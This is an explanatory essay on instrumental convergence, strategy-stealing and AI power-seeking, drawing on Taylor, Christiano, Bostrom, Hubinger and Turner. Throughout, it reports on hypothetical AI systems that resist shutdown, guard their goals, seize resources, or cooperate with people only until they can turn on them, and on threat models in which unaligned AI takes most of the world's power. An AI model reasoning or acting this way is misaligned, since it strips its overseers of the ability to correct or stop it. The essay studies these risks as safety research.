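# Would AI that gains power on behalf of humans keep humans in control?

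## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

Some aims are useful whatever else a person wants. Savings, good health, practical knowledge and influential friends would help a woman who plans to open a bakery, and also her neighbour who plans to sail round the world. AI safety researchers, who study how advanced artificial intelligence might do serious harm and how to prevent it, call an aim like this a *convergent instrumental subgoal*. It is instrumental because people pursue it for the sake of something else, and convergent because very different *final goals*, the things people want for their own sake, lead to it.

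An AI system that makes plans and carries them out could pursue the same subgoals, and most writers on the subject have treated this as a danger. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, drew a more hopeful conclusion in 2016. She argued that if the AI systems best at gathering money, security, knowledge and influence gather them for humans, humans will keep most of the world's power. If the best systems gather them for *alien values*, meaning final goals that humans would not endorse even after reflection, most of that power will serve those values instead. Taylor started from blog posts on AI control by Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at UC Berkeley.

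### Why almost any goal calls for power

The worry about AI goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm. His example was a robot that plays chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so if it plans ahead, it will act to prevent that. It will also guard its goal, because it would play less chess in future if someone changed that goal. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), Omohundro extended this reasoning to money, which the robot could spend on chess books and tutors, and from there to breaking into computers and robbing banks. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) states each drive as a conditional of this kind: if the goal is good chess, and more resources mean better chess, then get more resources.

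To do any of this, the robot needs only a goal, some ability to predict the effects of its actions, and no other goal that gets in the way, not malice or a love of life. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of the presentation that accompanied the 2008 paper, Omohundro remarked that a system seeking resources has no particular reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, thought "drive" was an unhelpful word because it suggests an urge. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) pointed out that nobody feels a drive to fill in a tax return, but most people have good instrumental reasons to do it. His *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that certain things would raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed five: self-preservation, keeping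 one's final goals from changing, better thinking and information, better technology, and resources.

He saw almost no limit to the resources an agent could have reason to acquire. An agent with mature technology could settle a large part of the observable universe by launching one self-copying space probe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet would then have a reason to gather resources elsewhere, for computing power or defences.

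The fear comes from combining this thesis with another in the same paper, the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, a very capable system's only final goal might be to calculate the digits of pi. The convergence thesis implies that even this goal could endanger people, because the calculation goes better with more computers, more energy and nobody able to interfere. Bostrom noted that humans might interfere, and that they are also made of matter the system could use. He added that such a system could cooperate with people while doing so produced more digits, and turn on them as soon as it expected more digits without them.

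Bostrom qualified this thesis. An agent that can't easily turn raw matter into something useful may not find expansion worthwhile, and an agent that arrives after its competitors have taken everything may have nowhere to expand. Other philosophers have criticized the thesis itself. Gallow used decision theory to test Bostrom's list and found support for only part of it, and Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenges how arguments for AI catastrophe use the thesis. Their criticism applies to the hopeful argument as well as the fearful one, since both assume that power serves most goals.

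### The same subgoals, pursued for someone else

The chess robot's reasoning leaves open whose goal the resources have to serve. An investment manager, for example, pursues money, a convergent subgoal, on behalf of her clients. She can do this well without asking whether they want it for a hospital wing or a yacht. An AI system could likewise pursue convergent subgoals for its *principal*, the person or group on whose behalf it acts.

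Bostrom's five categories carry over to this case, some more easily than others. Acquiring resources becomes acquiring them for the principal, and getting better information becomes getting it to the principal. Self-preservation becomes keeping the principal safe, and guarding one's goals becomes something like protecting the principal from manipulation. The AI system's own survival is harder to carry over. A useful assistant has the chess robot's reason to stay switched on, since it can do nothing for its principal once it is off. But the ability to switch it off is part of the principal's power, so a system that really aimed to increase that power would leave the switch alone and help the principal use it. Safety researchers call a system *corrigible* if it accepts and assists correction by its principal, including shutdown.

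*Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* gives the example of a restaurant kitchen. A chef who bakes a cake as one small part of running the restaurant can work out that the other chefs need clean plates, free counter space and money, whatever they are cooking. So the chef avoids using these up and makes more of them available when that is easy. The kitchen is an easy case, though, because all the chefs share the final goal of running the restaurant, while a pi-calculating machine shares no final goal with anyone.

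Taylor (2016), in *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf doesn't always require good priors*, fitted her argument about AI into two short paragraphs. It has four steps:

1. Convergent instrumental subgoals are mostly about gaining power.
2. An individual, human or AI, on whose behalf someone pursues these subgoals well will gain power.
3. If the most effective pursuit of these subgoals gives power to humans, and not to alien AI values, humans will remain in control of a high percentage of the power in the world.
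4. Unless some catastrophe stops every agent from ever settling space (Taylor's example is a severe nuclear winter), the human share of the *cosmic endowment*, all the resources in space that a civilisation could eventually reach, will roughly match the human share of power at the time of settlement.

"Power" in the first step means *flexible influence*, which is a means of shaping the future that the holder can decide how to use later. Money in the bank is the clearest example. Others had described the subgoals in similar terms. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announces a formal treatment of the subject, describes Omohundro's drives as tending to increase an agent's "general influence and freedom of action".

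The third step concerns shares. It isn't enough for AI to make people better off if it makes something else better off much faster. Suppose humans hold 99 of 100 units of wealth and a system with alien values holds the other one. If human wealth grows tenfold while the system's grows a thousandfold, humans end up far richer but own only about half of the total. This is why Taylor wrote about the *most effective* pursuit of the subgoals.

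In the fourth step, Taylor named the two factors that matter most for what eventually fills the universe: whether anyone can use the cosmic endowment at all, and the long-term balance of power between humans and AI systems. She gave no formula, but humans can expect a share of the endowment of about (1 − *c*) × *h*, where *c* is the chance of a catastrophe that closes off space for everyone and *h* is the human share of power when settlement begins if no such catastrophe occurs. If *c* is 5% and *h* is 80%, the expected share is 76%.

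On this arithmetic, a ten-point rise in the chance of catastrophe is about as bad as a ten-point fall in the human share. Taylor nonetheless set catastrophe aside, along with the task of making AI beneficial in the short term. She expected the balance of power to be most of the alignment problem, and the other parts to become easier to solve after some thought about this one. She did not argue for either expectation. The rest of the post is about a complication in the first step. There is more than one kind of power, and people with different values or beliefs will want different kinds.

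### The two posts by Christiano

Taylor's post opens with a passage from Christiano's *Scalable AI control* (2015). Christiano used "AI control" to mean getting AI systems to do what people want to the best of the systems' abilities. He restated this in more measurable terms as minimising the gap between how well AI systems can contribute to human values and how well they can pursue other values.

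Christiano's example of a gap was an AI party planner that learns from a reward button in the user's hand. Once the planner knows more about parties than the user does, the user can no longer judge its work properly, so it learns to produce plans that look good to the user, whether or not the party will be fun. If the same system is set to secure its own income, it uses its full skill to throw whatever party makes the most profit. Christiano argued that every advance in AI makes the system better at earning income but may not make it better at serving the user, and he wanted methods of control that keep working as systems become more capable.

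One difficulty, which Christiano discussed under the heading "Hard values, easy values", is that human values may be harder to realise than others. A just and happy society is harder to achieve than a large pile of paperclips, so an AI system that did better at making paperclips would not prove that anyone had failed to control it. Justice and paperclips have no common measure, so Christiano proposed comparing systems on subgoals that both sets of values share. For example, one can compare how much money a system earns when it works for people with how much it earns when it works for something else.

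He then made a stronger claim, which Taylor adopted. He wrote that even if researchers closed the gap only for these shared subgoals, it would be "pretty good news for AI safety", because catastrophic scenarios come mostly from AI systems failing to pursue convergent subgoals effectively on humans' behalf. The argument depends heavily on that "mostly", and he does not go through the scenarios in the post to support it.

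The other source, *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, also by Christiano, describes two ends of a spectrum in how much an AI system would have to know about its principal. At the ambitious end, the system learns a person's very long-term preferences so well that it could go on pursuing them if the person died tomorrow, or rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want if humanity disappeared. It may act over months or years in ways the person would never have chosen. At the narrow end, the system learns the subgoals and instrumental values the person is already pursuing, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing one bug without creating others. A narrow learner may correct mistakes, but only those the person would recognise.

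Christiano thought the ambitious project would be very hard. People give inconsistent answers to simple questions, like how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, and he doubted that a unified "what I want" exists in many such cases. The system would also need positions on matters like population ethics (how to value bringing more or fewer people into existence) and technologies nobody has imagined yet. He did not see how anyone would solve this even with unlimited computing power.

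The narrow project looked tractable but seemed too small, because a clever enough machine can make far better long-term plans than humans can, people will want to use those plans, and a system that only refines human plans won't supply them. Christiano's main reply was that people already have some very large subgoals, including "remaining in effective control of the AI systems I deploy", acquiring resources and influence, and better understanding the world and their own wishes. A system might learn these robustly and pursue them with all its ingenuity. He argued that such a system would not necessarily fall behind in ordinary competition, and that what it acquired would stay under meaningful human control if its users preferred that.

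Christiano had two further replies. A system might learn enough about a person's short-term aims to help them think with fewer errors, and then approach their final values through their own deliberation. Or people working with AI assistants might learn to make very sophisticated plans themselves, and would then need help only with short-term aims. He acknowledged that the system would still have to learn a robust concept of "meaningful control", and that researchers did not understand very well how narrow learning relates to the larger problem.

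Together, the two posts lower what alignment has to achieve, which was their appeal. In their account, an *aligned AI* only has to try to do what its principal wants, which it can do without knowing the principal's final values, and be about as good at earning, protecting and finding things out for people as any rival system is at doing so for other ends. Nobody has to get human values fully right before handing the future to a machine, as the more ambitious approach requires. People can leave the hard questions about what is ultimately worth having until later and still have the means to act on the answers. Researchers can also start now, because they can test whether a method makes a system better at getting things for its user.

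### What has to be true for it to work

Taylor's conclusion is conditional, and a good many of its conditions do not appear in the four steps.

The second step assumes that an AI system gathering power for its principal is working for that principal, and not for its developer or for some goal picked up in training. This assumption matters more as people hand over more work. In an interview with Filan (2021), Christiano said that once AI systems do almost all the work, and do it at cross purposes with people, the systems' aims will determine what happens. The principal also has to be able to tell whether the power is still theirs, because an account can show a large balance even when they can no longer move the money. And the system has to know which kind of power to gather while knowing little about what the principal values or believes. This is difficult in at least some cases, because it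 can't always rank options by power without knowing something about the goals they are meant to serve.

The argument depends more on the third step, which assumes that humans, who hold nearly all the power today, can match whatever an unaligned rival does with its share. Christiano later called this the *strategy-stealing assumption*. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI can use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that wins similar flexible influence. The assumption fails if a small group with alien values can win by threats, recklessness or persuasion, and careful people cannot or will not respond the same way.

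It is also in trouble if aligned systems are much worse at the job. The performance, money or speed people lose by using an aligned system instead of an unaligned one is usually called the *alignment tax*. Christiano (2017), in slides for *Scalable AI control*, a talk with the same title as the blog post, asks for an aligned version of each AI system that is nearly as efficient as the original. Without one, he writes, people have an incentive to skimp on alignment, unaligned AI grows in influence, and society faces a legal and political problem whose difficulty depends on how close the aligned version comes to the original's efficiency.

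The third step also moves from individuals to humanity as a whole. A million people might each have an assistant that serves them faithfully and competes hard for them, and the competition might still produce an outcome none of them wanted.

The fourth step goes from a share of power to a share of space, so it is about who holds the resources, but people who care about the long-run future generally care about how those resources are used. For human power to produce a future that humans would value, the people who hold it have to use it in line with their *preferences-on-reflection*, meaning what they would want after thinking well and being well informed. For example, a family could own a galaxy but use it to serve a creed that a persuasive AI had talked their grandparents into.

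## If humans start with most of the power, can they be sure of keeping their share?

Humans hold nearly all the power today, but Taylor's argument depends on their keeping a large share once an AI system with alien values starts competing for it. In a short mathematical follow-up to her 2016 post, she showed that in a certain kind of game, a large majority can keep roughly the share it started with, on average, by copying whatever the minority does. Most of the debate since then has been about how closely the real world resembles that game.

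### The game

Taylor's model has *n* players. Each picks one action from the same list, and the rules divide a fixed prize among them based on their choices. The prize can represent the cosmic endowment, and each player can represent one unit of today's power, such as a certain amount of money and computing. The division may also depend on a fact *X* about the world that the players don't know, such as where the richest minerals lie.

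If *s*ᵢ is the share that goes to player *i*, the game has to meet three conditions:

- No share is negative, so *s*ᵢ ≥ 0 for every player.
- The shares add up to the whole prize, so *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ = 1. Taylor called a game with these first two properties a *unit-sum game*.
- The game is *symmetric*, meaning that shares depend on what the players do and not on who they are. If two players swap actions, they swap shares, and everyone else's share stays the same.

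Every player belongs to exactly one coalition. A coalition's *policy* is its plan for what its members will do, and the plan can involve chance. For example, the members might toss a coin together and all dig in the north if it lands heads. The model therefore uses expected shares, which are averages over the possible outcomes.

### Why copying works

Taylor's main result, her Theorem 2, concerns a coalition that contains at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number greater than 1. Given the policies of all the other coalitions, this large coalition has a policy of its own that earns it at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the expected shares, whatever *X* turns out to be. The proof goes like this:

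1. Treat everyone outside the large coalition as a single rival with *m* members. The rival has at most 1/*k* of the players, so *m* is at most *n*/*k*.
2. The large coalition then has enough members to form *k* − 1 groups of *m* players each. Any players left over can do as they like.
3. Each group follows the rival's policy, tossing its own coins.
4. There are now *k* groups of the same size following the same policy, namely the rival and its *k* − 1 copies. The rules of a symmetric game can't tell them apart, so they all have the same expected share.
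5. These *k* equal shares can't add up to more than 1, so the rival expects at most 1/*k*. Everything else goes to the large coalition.

With *k* = 100, there might be 99 players whose AI systems work for humans and one whose system has alien values. If each of the 99 copies that player's policy, all 100 players expect a hundredth of the prize, so humans expect 99% of it. The 99 players don't have to know anything about *X*, because the policy they copy already reflects whatever their rival has worked out about it.

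This is an average, so it doesn't guarantee that humans will keep their share. If a single winner takes the whole prize, the same 99 players together have a 99% chance of getting everything and a 1% chance of getting nothing.

### The players left over

The coalition's guaranteed share of the prize equals its share of the players if the players divide evenly into groups the size of the rival, and is smaller otherwise. For example, a coalition of 70 players out of 100 faces a rival of 30, so it can form two copies of the rival, with ten players left over. The rival then expects at most a third of the prize, so the coalition can count on two thirds rather than 70%.

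A better proof wouldn't have closed that gap, because a majority can lose a symmetric game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. One reader of Taylor's post thought this was obviously impossible and that the theorem merely restated the point, and Taylor agreed that the result was unsurprising. A counterexample posted in reply has five players, each of whom picks red or blue. Those who picked the less popular colour win, and each loser pays 1 into a pot that the winners split equally. If everyone picks the same colour, nobody pays.

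Suppose two of the players form a coalition and always pick one red and one blue. The other three can respond in two ways, apart from swapping the colours:

| The three pick | Payoff to the three | Payoff to the two | Share for the three | Share for the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All blue | −3 | +3 | 0% | 100% |
| Two blue, one red | −0.5 | +0.5 | 50% | 50% |

If the three all pick blue, there are four blues and one red. The four blues pay 1 each, and the lone red, who belongs to the pair, collects 4. The pair's other member pays 1, so the pair gains 3. If the three split, there are three blues and two reds, so each red collects 1.5. Together, the three receive 1.5 and pay 2, so they lose 0.5. They can't do better than that even if they see the pair's choices first.

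Adding 1 to each player's payoff and dividing by 5 turns this into a unit-sum game, with the shares in the last two columns. Three players make up 60% of the total but can get at most half. Taylor's theorem guarantees half to a coalition of that size, so this example shows that the theorem's bound can't be improved. Versions with more colours show the same for other coalition sizes. With 34 colours, for instance, 67 players facing a coalition of 34 can get at most half, although they make up almost two thirds of the total.

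The three are at a disadvantage because they are an odd number of players. Two of them can copy the pair, but the third has no partner and loses. In the same game with seven players, a coalition of four beats a coalition of three, because four players make two complete pairs. The three also have a reason to split up. If two of them pick different colours and keep their winnings to themselves, they come out 0.5 ahead, and the third is down by 1. The theorem doesn't account for this incentive because it treats the majority as a single coalition.

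This matters little when the rival is small. If the rival has three of 200 players, or 1.5%, the theorem caps its expected share at 1/66, or about 1.52%. The leftover players become a serious problem only when the rival holds roughly a third of the power.

### What the game offers a minority

A minority has no guarantee of keeping its share. Taylor proves (Theorem 1) that for any number of players there are symmetric unit-sum games in which any majority can take as close to the whole prize as one likes. Her example works like a game in which 100 players each name a number from 1 to 100, and those who named the most popular number share the prize equally. A coalition of 51 can secretly draw a number at random and all name it, which makes it the most popular. Each of the 49 outsiders has one chance in 100 of naming it too, and would then have to split the prize with at least 51 others. Together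 the outsiders can expect less than 1% of the prize, and a longer list of numbers would reduce their share further.

So no strategy can protect a minority in every game of this kind. Copying its rival doesn't help, because the minority has too few members to make even one copy. This helps humans only while they are the majority. If systems with alien values held 51% of the power, humans would have no guaranteed outcome, even if they held the other 49%.

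Taylor doubted that a real majority could make the guessing trick work, because the trick fails if the number leaks, and a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the other way round. Her copying theorem avoids this weakness because each copying group is only as big as the rival and only has to keep its coin tosses as private as the rival keeps its own.

### From the game to the world

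In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) wrote that for the 99-to-1 result to hold outside the game, humans would have to be able to match any strategy open to an unaligned AI of similar size and gain about as much flexible influence from it. The title refers to this condition.

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from the mathematics of board games. In the 1940s John Nash showed that the second player in the game of Hex can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too. Neither Nash's proof nor Christiano's version requires anyone to actually steal a strategy.

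He began with the claim that the long-run future depends roughly on what is physically possible and on how much influence each set of preferences has. He thought people today can do little to change what is possible, which depends mostly on distant stars. Settling space sooner would bring more resources within reach, but human decisions change the date by only decades, while astronomical events take billions of years. He also expected powerful groups to settle eventually on outcomes that couldn't be made better for all of them at once, since otherwise they would all have a reason to change course. If he is right, then apart from causing extinction, what people do now matters mainly by shifting influence from some preferences to others.

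Today, much of that influence comes from controlling resources, and strategies for gaining resources seem easiest to copy. An aligned AI can do exactly what an unaligned one does to make money, "except the money goes into the aligned AI's bank account instead". Others can also copy the strategy of working mainly with people who share one's values, as long as their own values are at least as common. A majority can therefore copy it from a minority, but not the reverse, which is the same asymmetry as in Taylor's two theorems.

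Some strategies are harder to copy. Christiano imagined a parliament whose obscure rules let a clever member advance one set of values in a way that nobody with other values could imitate. The others might be able to set up a fairer parliament, but he wasn't sure that even this would restore the balance. He treated the assumption as a plausible default, though he admitted that there is no clean argument for it, and he listed eleven ways it could fail. The first, which he thought most important, is that people might learn to build smart AI systems without learning to align them. If every smart system wants paperclips, building one helps only people who want paperclips.

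He concluded that strategy-stealing "isn't really true" but is close enough that people can basically act as if it were, and then study the failures one at a time. He added that besides copying a minority's strategy, a human majority can stop the minority from doing something harmful.

Many readers disagreed with the verdict. In a small poll attached to the post, 23 of them estimated the probability that the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on. The median was 28%, and only four answers were above 50%. The respondents were self-selected, so the poll is weak evidence about expert opinion, but it shows that people who took the argument seriously often rejected its conclusion. *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021) argues that Taylor's theorems give Christiano's picture little support, because one holds only in a very particular game and the other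 assumes the size of the coalition and its knowledge of everyone else's strategy. On this view, it is practically impossible to make the assumption true, though it is still useful for thinking about competition between AI systems.

Some of the disagreement is about what the assumption is for. Wei Dai, who pressed Christiano at length in the comments on the 2019 post, suggested that it works better as a goal for researchers to pursue. Christiano agreed that the goal deserved its own name. A goal can be worth pursuing even if the world is far from it, so the poll and the criticism count less against the assumption when it is read this way.

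### What the proof needs

The proof relies most on the assumption of symmetry. In Taylor's game, a player who works for humans can make any move that a player with alien values can make, and gets the same reward for it. In reality the two sides have different needs. For example, humans need air and food, and a machine does not. Differences like this make threats, recklessness and persuasion a problem for the assumption.

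Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models humanity bargaining over one unit of resources with a population of AI systems far more capable than humans. Humans get a share *x*, and the AI side keeps 1 − *x*. Without human labour, institutions and infrastructure, the AI side can produce only a fraction *θ* of what it could produce with them. If it cares nothing about humans, it will therefore cooperate with them only if its share, 1 − *x*, is greater than the *θ* it could produce alone.

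In Mohseni's model, if AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, humans need a tenth of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI. If a tenth is also enough to keep human labour and institutions running, the two sides can find a deal that leaves humans better off than before, as long as the AI side can do less than 90% as well on its own (*θ* < 90%). Once it can do 95% as well, no such deal exists unless humans can make the AI side lose enough from a breakdown in bargaining. An AI side that needed nothing from humans would gain from such a deal only if it would lose more than a tenth of its output in a breakdown.

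In this model, humans have all the resources before AI arrives, but this doesn't protect their share, because bargaining protects only what each side would have if talks failed. Mohseni assumes, and does not prove, that humans lose this leverage as AI improves. The result shows that a head start may be worth little to people who don't have aligned AI to defend it. It doesn't refute Christiano, since no AI systems compete on humanity's behalf in the bargain.

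Taylor's argument also depends on the prize being fixed. As Lukas Finnveden pointed out in the comments on Christiano's post, it works only if one side's loss is the other side's gain. In a real conflict both sides can lose, and one may mind its losses less than the other does.

Even in a perfectly symmetric game, the majority has to know what to copy to keep its share. Suppose 99 humans and one alien each pick one of 1,000 boxes, and those who pick the box with the prize share it equally. The alien knows which box that is. If the humans know the alien's plan, they all pick the same box and get 99% of the prize. If they don't, the best they can do is pick 99 different boxes. They then have a 9.9% chance of finding the prize and have to split it with the alien, so they get about 5% of it on average.

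When Wei Dai raised the possibility of "cryptic strategies" that humans and their AI systems can't observe or understand, Christiano replied that he pictured the aligned system finding such a strategy by whatever procedure its rival had used, not by watching the rival. In the box game, the humans' systems would do the same research and arrive at the same box. The humans then don't need to spy on the rival, but they do need AI that is as good as the rival's at finding strategies.

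*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* uses two hedge funds to show why a party that starts with most of the resources may not keep its share. A fund with a million dollars loses $100,000 to a competitor by mistake. In principle, it can split its remaining money into nine funds of the competitor's size, have each trade as the competitor does, and keep 90% of the combined money. But the competitor may hide its methods, or it may use a machine learning model that the larger fund lacks the engineers to build. These problems are connected, since with the competitor's code and data, the larger fund could run the same model without those engineers. The essay gives this as a reason to study how AI systems work internally, so that people can learn their strategies in enough detail to use them.

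A strategy may also depend on its owner's circumstances, which Taylor saw as a major problem. The best way to gain resources varies with things like location, and advice on where to dig is little use to someone on another continent. She suggested treating each action in the game as a method for turning a player's circumstances into a plan, which other players could then apply to their own circumstances. But she didn't know how to extract such a method from another agent's behaviour, and left the question open. The game also has only one round, so no player can take a resource first and shut the others out. In reality, once someone has bought the only deep-water port, others can't get one by copying the plan.

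Wei Dai's deepest objection was that an aligned AI system, as Christiano had described it, can't literally run the same procedure as an unaligned one, because it serves the nearer aims of its users instead of planning towards a fixed final goal. Wei Dai compared the users to someone playing chess against a superhuman machine. They can see that the machine is getting the better position, but all they can do about it is hand every move to a machine of their own that plays simply to win. If they keep control of the moves, they lose, and if they give it up, their system no longer defers to them in the way that was supposed to make it safe.

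Christiano answered that good plans for shaping the long-run future should translate into good plans for gaining flexible influence. Even a system that understood nothing about its user could look for a strategy that serves many different long-term goals, and he saw no reason it should do worse than that. By a user's short-term preferences he meant something broad, such as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", rather than detailed instructions for running a car company. The reply is reasonable but limited, because he called this translation of plans the content of the assumption, so it can't also be evidence for the assumption.

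He also conceded that a system trained only by narrow value learning, which had looked tractable because it requires so little, would probably not be aligned and competitive enough for the strategy-stealing argument to apply. This concession bears on his earlier case for modest alignment. He now saw narrow learning as one step in building a more capable system.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed in the comments on the post that humans would probably keep at least 99% of resources if they already held that much, had solved alignment and weren't fighting among themselves. But he found it hard to see how the world would get there. He usually worried about futures in which people fail to solve alignment and deploy the systems anyway, and in those he expected unaligned AI to end up with most of the resources. Humans would then be the minority, so copying would no longer protect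 them.

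## Can an AI gather power for someone without knowing what they value or believe?

An AI system can earn money for a person without asking what the money is for, because money has unusually many uses. Other sources of power, such as farmland and patents, are worth much more to some people than to others. A system that gathers these has to choose between them, and the right choice may depend on things it doesn't know about the person.

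### Green panels and blue panels

Taylor's *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf doesn't always require good priors* illustrates this problem with a sun that will turn either green or blue in ten years. Nobody knows which, and people disagree because they have different *priors*, the beliefs they hold before seeing any evidence. Those who expect a green sun buy solar panels that absorb green light, and the others buy panels that absorb blue. A single number can't describe how powerful any of these people are, because each person's power depends on which color the sun turns.

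If the user expects green, the AI should buy green panels. If the user hasn't decided, or the AI can't find out what they think, Taylor suggests copying the market. If 60% of the panels people buy absorb green, the AI spends 60% of its user's budget on green panels and 40% on blue.

Suppose every panel costs the same, people buy 1,000 panels in total, and the user accounts for 10% of the spending. The other buyers own 540 green panels and 360 blue ones, and only panels that match the sun produce energy. The user's share of all the energy then depends on which 100 panels the system buys:

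| The user's panels | Share if the sun turns green | Share if the sun turns blue |
|---|---|---|
| 60 green, 40 blue | 10% | 10% |
| 50 green, 50 blue | 8.5% | 12.2% |
| 100 green | 15.6% | 0% |
| 100 blue | 0% | 21.7% |

Copying the market's 60/40 split keeps the user at 10% whatever happens. Because blue panels are scarcer, an even split is a small bet on blue, though it might look more neutral. Putting everything into green raises the user's share by more than half in one world and leaves them with nothing in the other. The user would have to think green at least 64% likely for this to offer a larger expected share than copying the market.

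A user who wanted the largest expected share and thought green had a 60% chance would also choose the 60/40 split. In effect, the system uses the market's beliefs about the sun. A user who is rightly sure of green therefore ends up with 10% when they could have had 15.6%. Taylor accepted this because the user is no worse off than before. The method works even for someone with only a tenth of the wealth, because here a panel produces the same energy whatever the other buyers do. A minority had no such guarantee in Taylor's symmetric games.

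The same method covers *discount rates*, which measure how much less someone cares about the future than the present. Taylor compares these to priors about which times matter. If 70% of all investment pays off within ten years and 30% pays off later, a system that divides its user's money in the same proportions keeps the user's share of power equal in both periods. The system can also treat preferences about which parts of the universe to settle as priors about which places matter.

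Taylor's general method is to choose a benchmark, such as an unaligned AI system that the user has to compete with, and estimate what kinds of power it would try to acquire. Designers then build an aligned system that acquires the same kinds of power for the user. The aligned system's priors can be poor, as long as they are close to the benchmark's.

How much power humans keep depends on whether the system copies the rival or the market. Suppose humans own 99 units of wealth and invest 70% of it in influence over the next ten years and the rest in the more distant future, while an unaligned AI invests its single unit entirely in the more distant future. The AI has 1% of the wealth but about 3.3% of the long-term power. In his 2019 essay on strategy-stealing, Christiano allowed that an AI with unusually long horizons might get a one-time advantage like this, but he didn't think it changed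 the basic picture. Wei Dai replied that people could still lose much of what the universe has to offer if, on reflection, they would wish they had cared more about the long term. Humans could prevent the loss by copying the AI's investments, but only by giving up influence over the next ten years, which many of them care about more.

The recipe also lets the user match the benchmark only in the kinds of power that the benchmark pursues. A machine has no use for clean air, so a system that copied the benchmark's purchases exactly would not buy any.

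### An AI that is better at some goals than others

A system may know which kinds of power to gather but be better at gathering some than others. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, calls a method of pursuing goals *value-neutral* if it favours no set of values over the rest. If people with different values all start using such a method, each set of values keeps the share of resources it had before.

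To measure this, Hubinger doesn't fall back on shared subgoals, as Christiano had. He compares success at the goals themselves, using a percentile in place of the amount achieved:

1. Take a *utility function* *U*, which scores actions by how well they serve some goal, and a rule for drawing actions at random.
2. Rank the actions by *U*, and imagine a simple machine that draws at random from the top fraction *q* of the ranking.
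3. Find the smallest *q* at which this machine does at least as well as the AI system.
4. The system's *optimisation power* for that goal is opt_U = −log₂ *q*.

A system has an opt_U of 3 if it does as well as a random draw from the best eighth of actions, because halving the set of actions three times leaves an eighth. It has an opt_U of 10 if it does as well as a random draw from the best 1/1,024. Reaching the top thousandth of actions is a comparable achievement whether the goal is a just society or making paperclips.

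Hubinger then considers a whole training process, which takes a goal and produces an AI system to pursue it. He calls the process *compatible with strategy-stealing* if opt_U is about the same for every goal in a chosen set, meaning that the scores have a small standard deviation. The set should include all the values people might want their AI systems to serve.

Suppose a training process produces systems that score 10 at pursuing a company's profit and 5 at pursuing its customers' happiness, for a standard deviation of 2.5. A process whose systems scored 7 on both would have a standard deviation of zero, although they would be worse at making money. Now suppose the company gives half its resources to each goal, and the first process's systems quadruple the half for profit but only double the half for happiness. Both goals now have more resources, but profit's share has risen from half to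 two thirds, even though nobody chose that change and the systems did as they were told.

Hubinger thinks current training methods have this bias, because they work best for goals that are easy to measure. His example is an AI that tries to do whatever Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asks. Pichai presumably wants Google to make money and also wants the world to be in a good state. If the system is much better at making money than at improving the world, he may give it a lot of influence to make money without realising that his other values will lose out. Competition from companies with similar systems could also force him to do this knowingly. People could tell the system to hold back on the aims it understands until it has worked out the rest, as one reader suggested, but a company that did so might fall behind one that didn't.

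The measure has weaknesses. Its results depend on how one draws the random actions. Hubinger suggests a rule that favours simple actions. The measure also gives no score for a goal that nothing can advance, such as building perpetual motion machines, because every action serves such a goal equally well.

Wei Dai pointed out that Hubinger had been using "strategy-stealing" in two senses. Sometimes he meant that an AI system can copy what other agents do, which was Christiano's question. At other times he meant that many copies of one system, put to work for different values, would favour none of those values. A perfectly neutral system could still be too weak to match its rivals. A system biased towards profit could match a rival with the same bias, so its users would keep their share of the world's resources, but their subtler aims would lose ground everywhere.

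Hubinger agrees that the ideas are distinct but expects them to coincide in practice, because copying an existing AI system is easier than designing a new one. If nearly every advanced system has the same design, humans can match a rival with alien values as long as that design serves human values as well as it serves the rival's.

### Can anyone rank power without knowing the goal?

Both Taylor's argument and the fears it answers treat power as something a person can have more or less of, whatever they want. The best-known attempt to make this precise is a set of theorems by Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher, and his co-authors. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a position *s* as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over a range of goals:

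POWER(*s*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × E[*V**(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V**(*s*) is the total reward the agent would collect from *s* onwards if it acted perfectly, with later rewards discounted by a factor *γ* per step. *R*(*s*) is the reward for already being at *s*, which the agent can't affect. E is the average over goals, and the fraction in front turns the total into an amount per step.

One of their examples is a small maze. The agent can shut down for good, go left to a pair of rooms, or go right to another pair. Each state, including shutdown, has a random value between 0 and 1 that depends on the agent's goal. Shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. On the right, the agent can settle in either room, so its power there is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. On the left, it can stay in one room but can visit the other only every second step, so a patient agent's power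 there is about 0.58.

These figures depend on which goals go into the average. If the only goal were to shut down, the shutdown state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore start with any set of goals and consider every way of shuffling the values those goals assign to states. If the options at one state include a relabelled copy of all the options at another, the first state has at least as much power as the second in at least half of the shuffles. Many environments in which an agent can be shut down have this structure, and in those, staying on is better for most goals.

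Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended this work in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). In a toy example, they raised the minimum proportion of shuffles that favour avoiding shutdown from a half to three quarters. They also showed that the tendency appears even in agents that act imperfectly, as long as someone could point the same decision procedure at many different goals.

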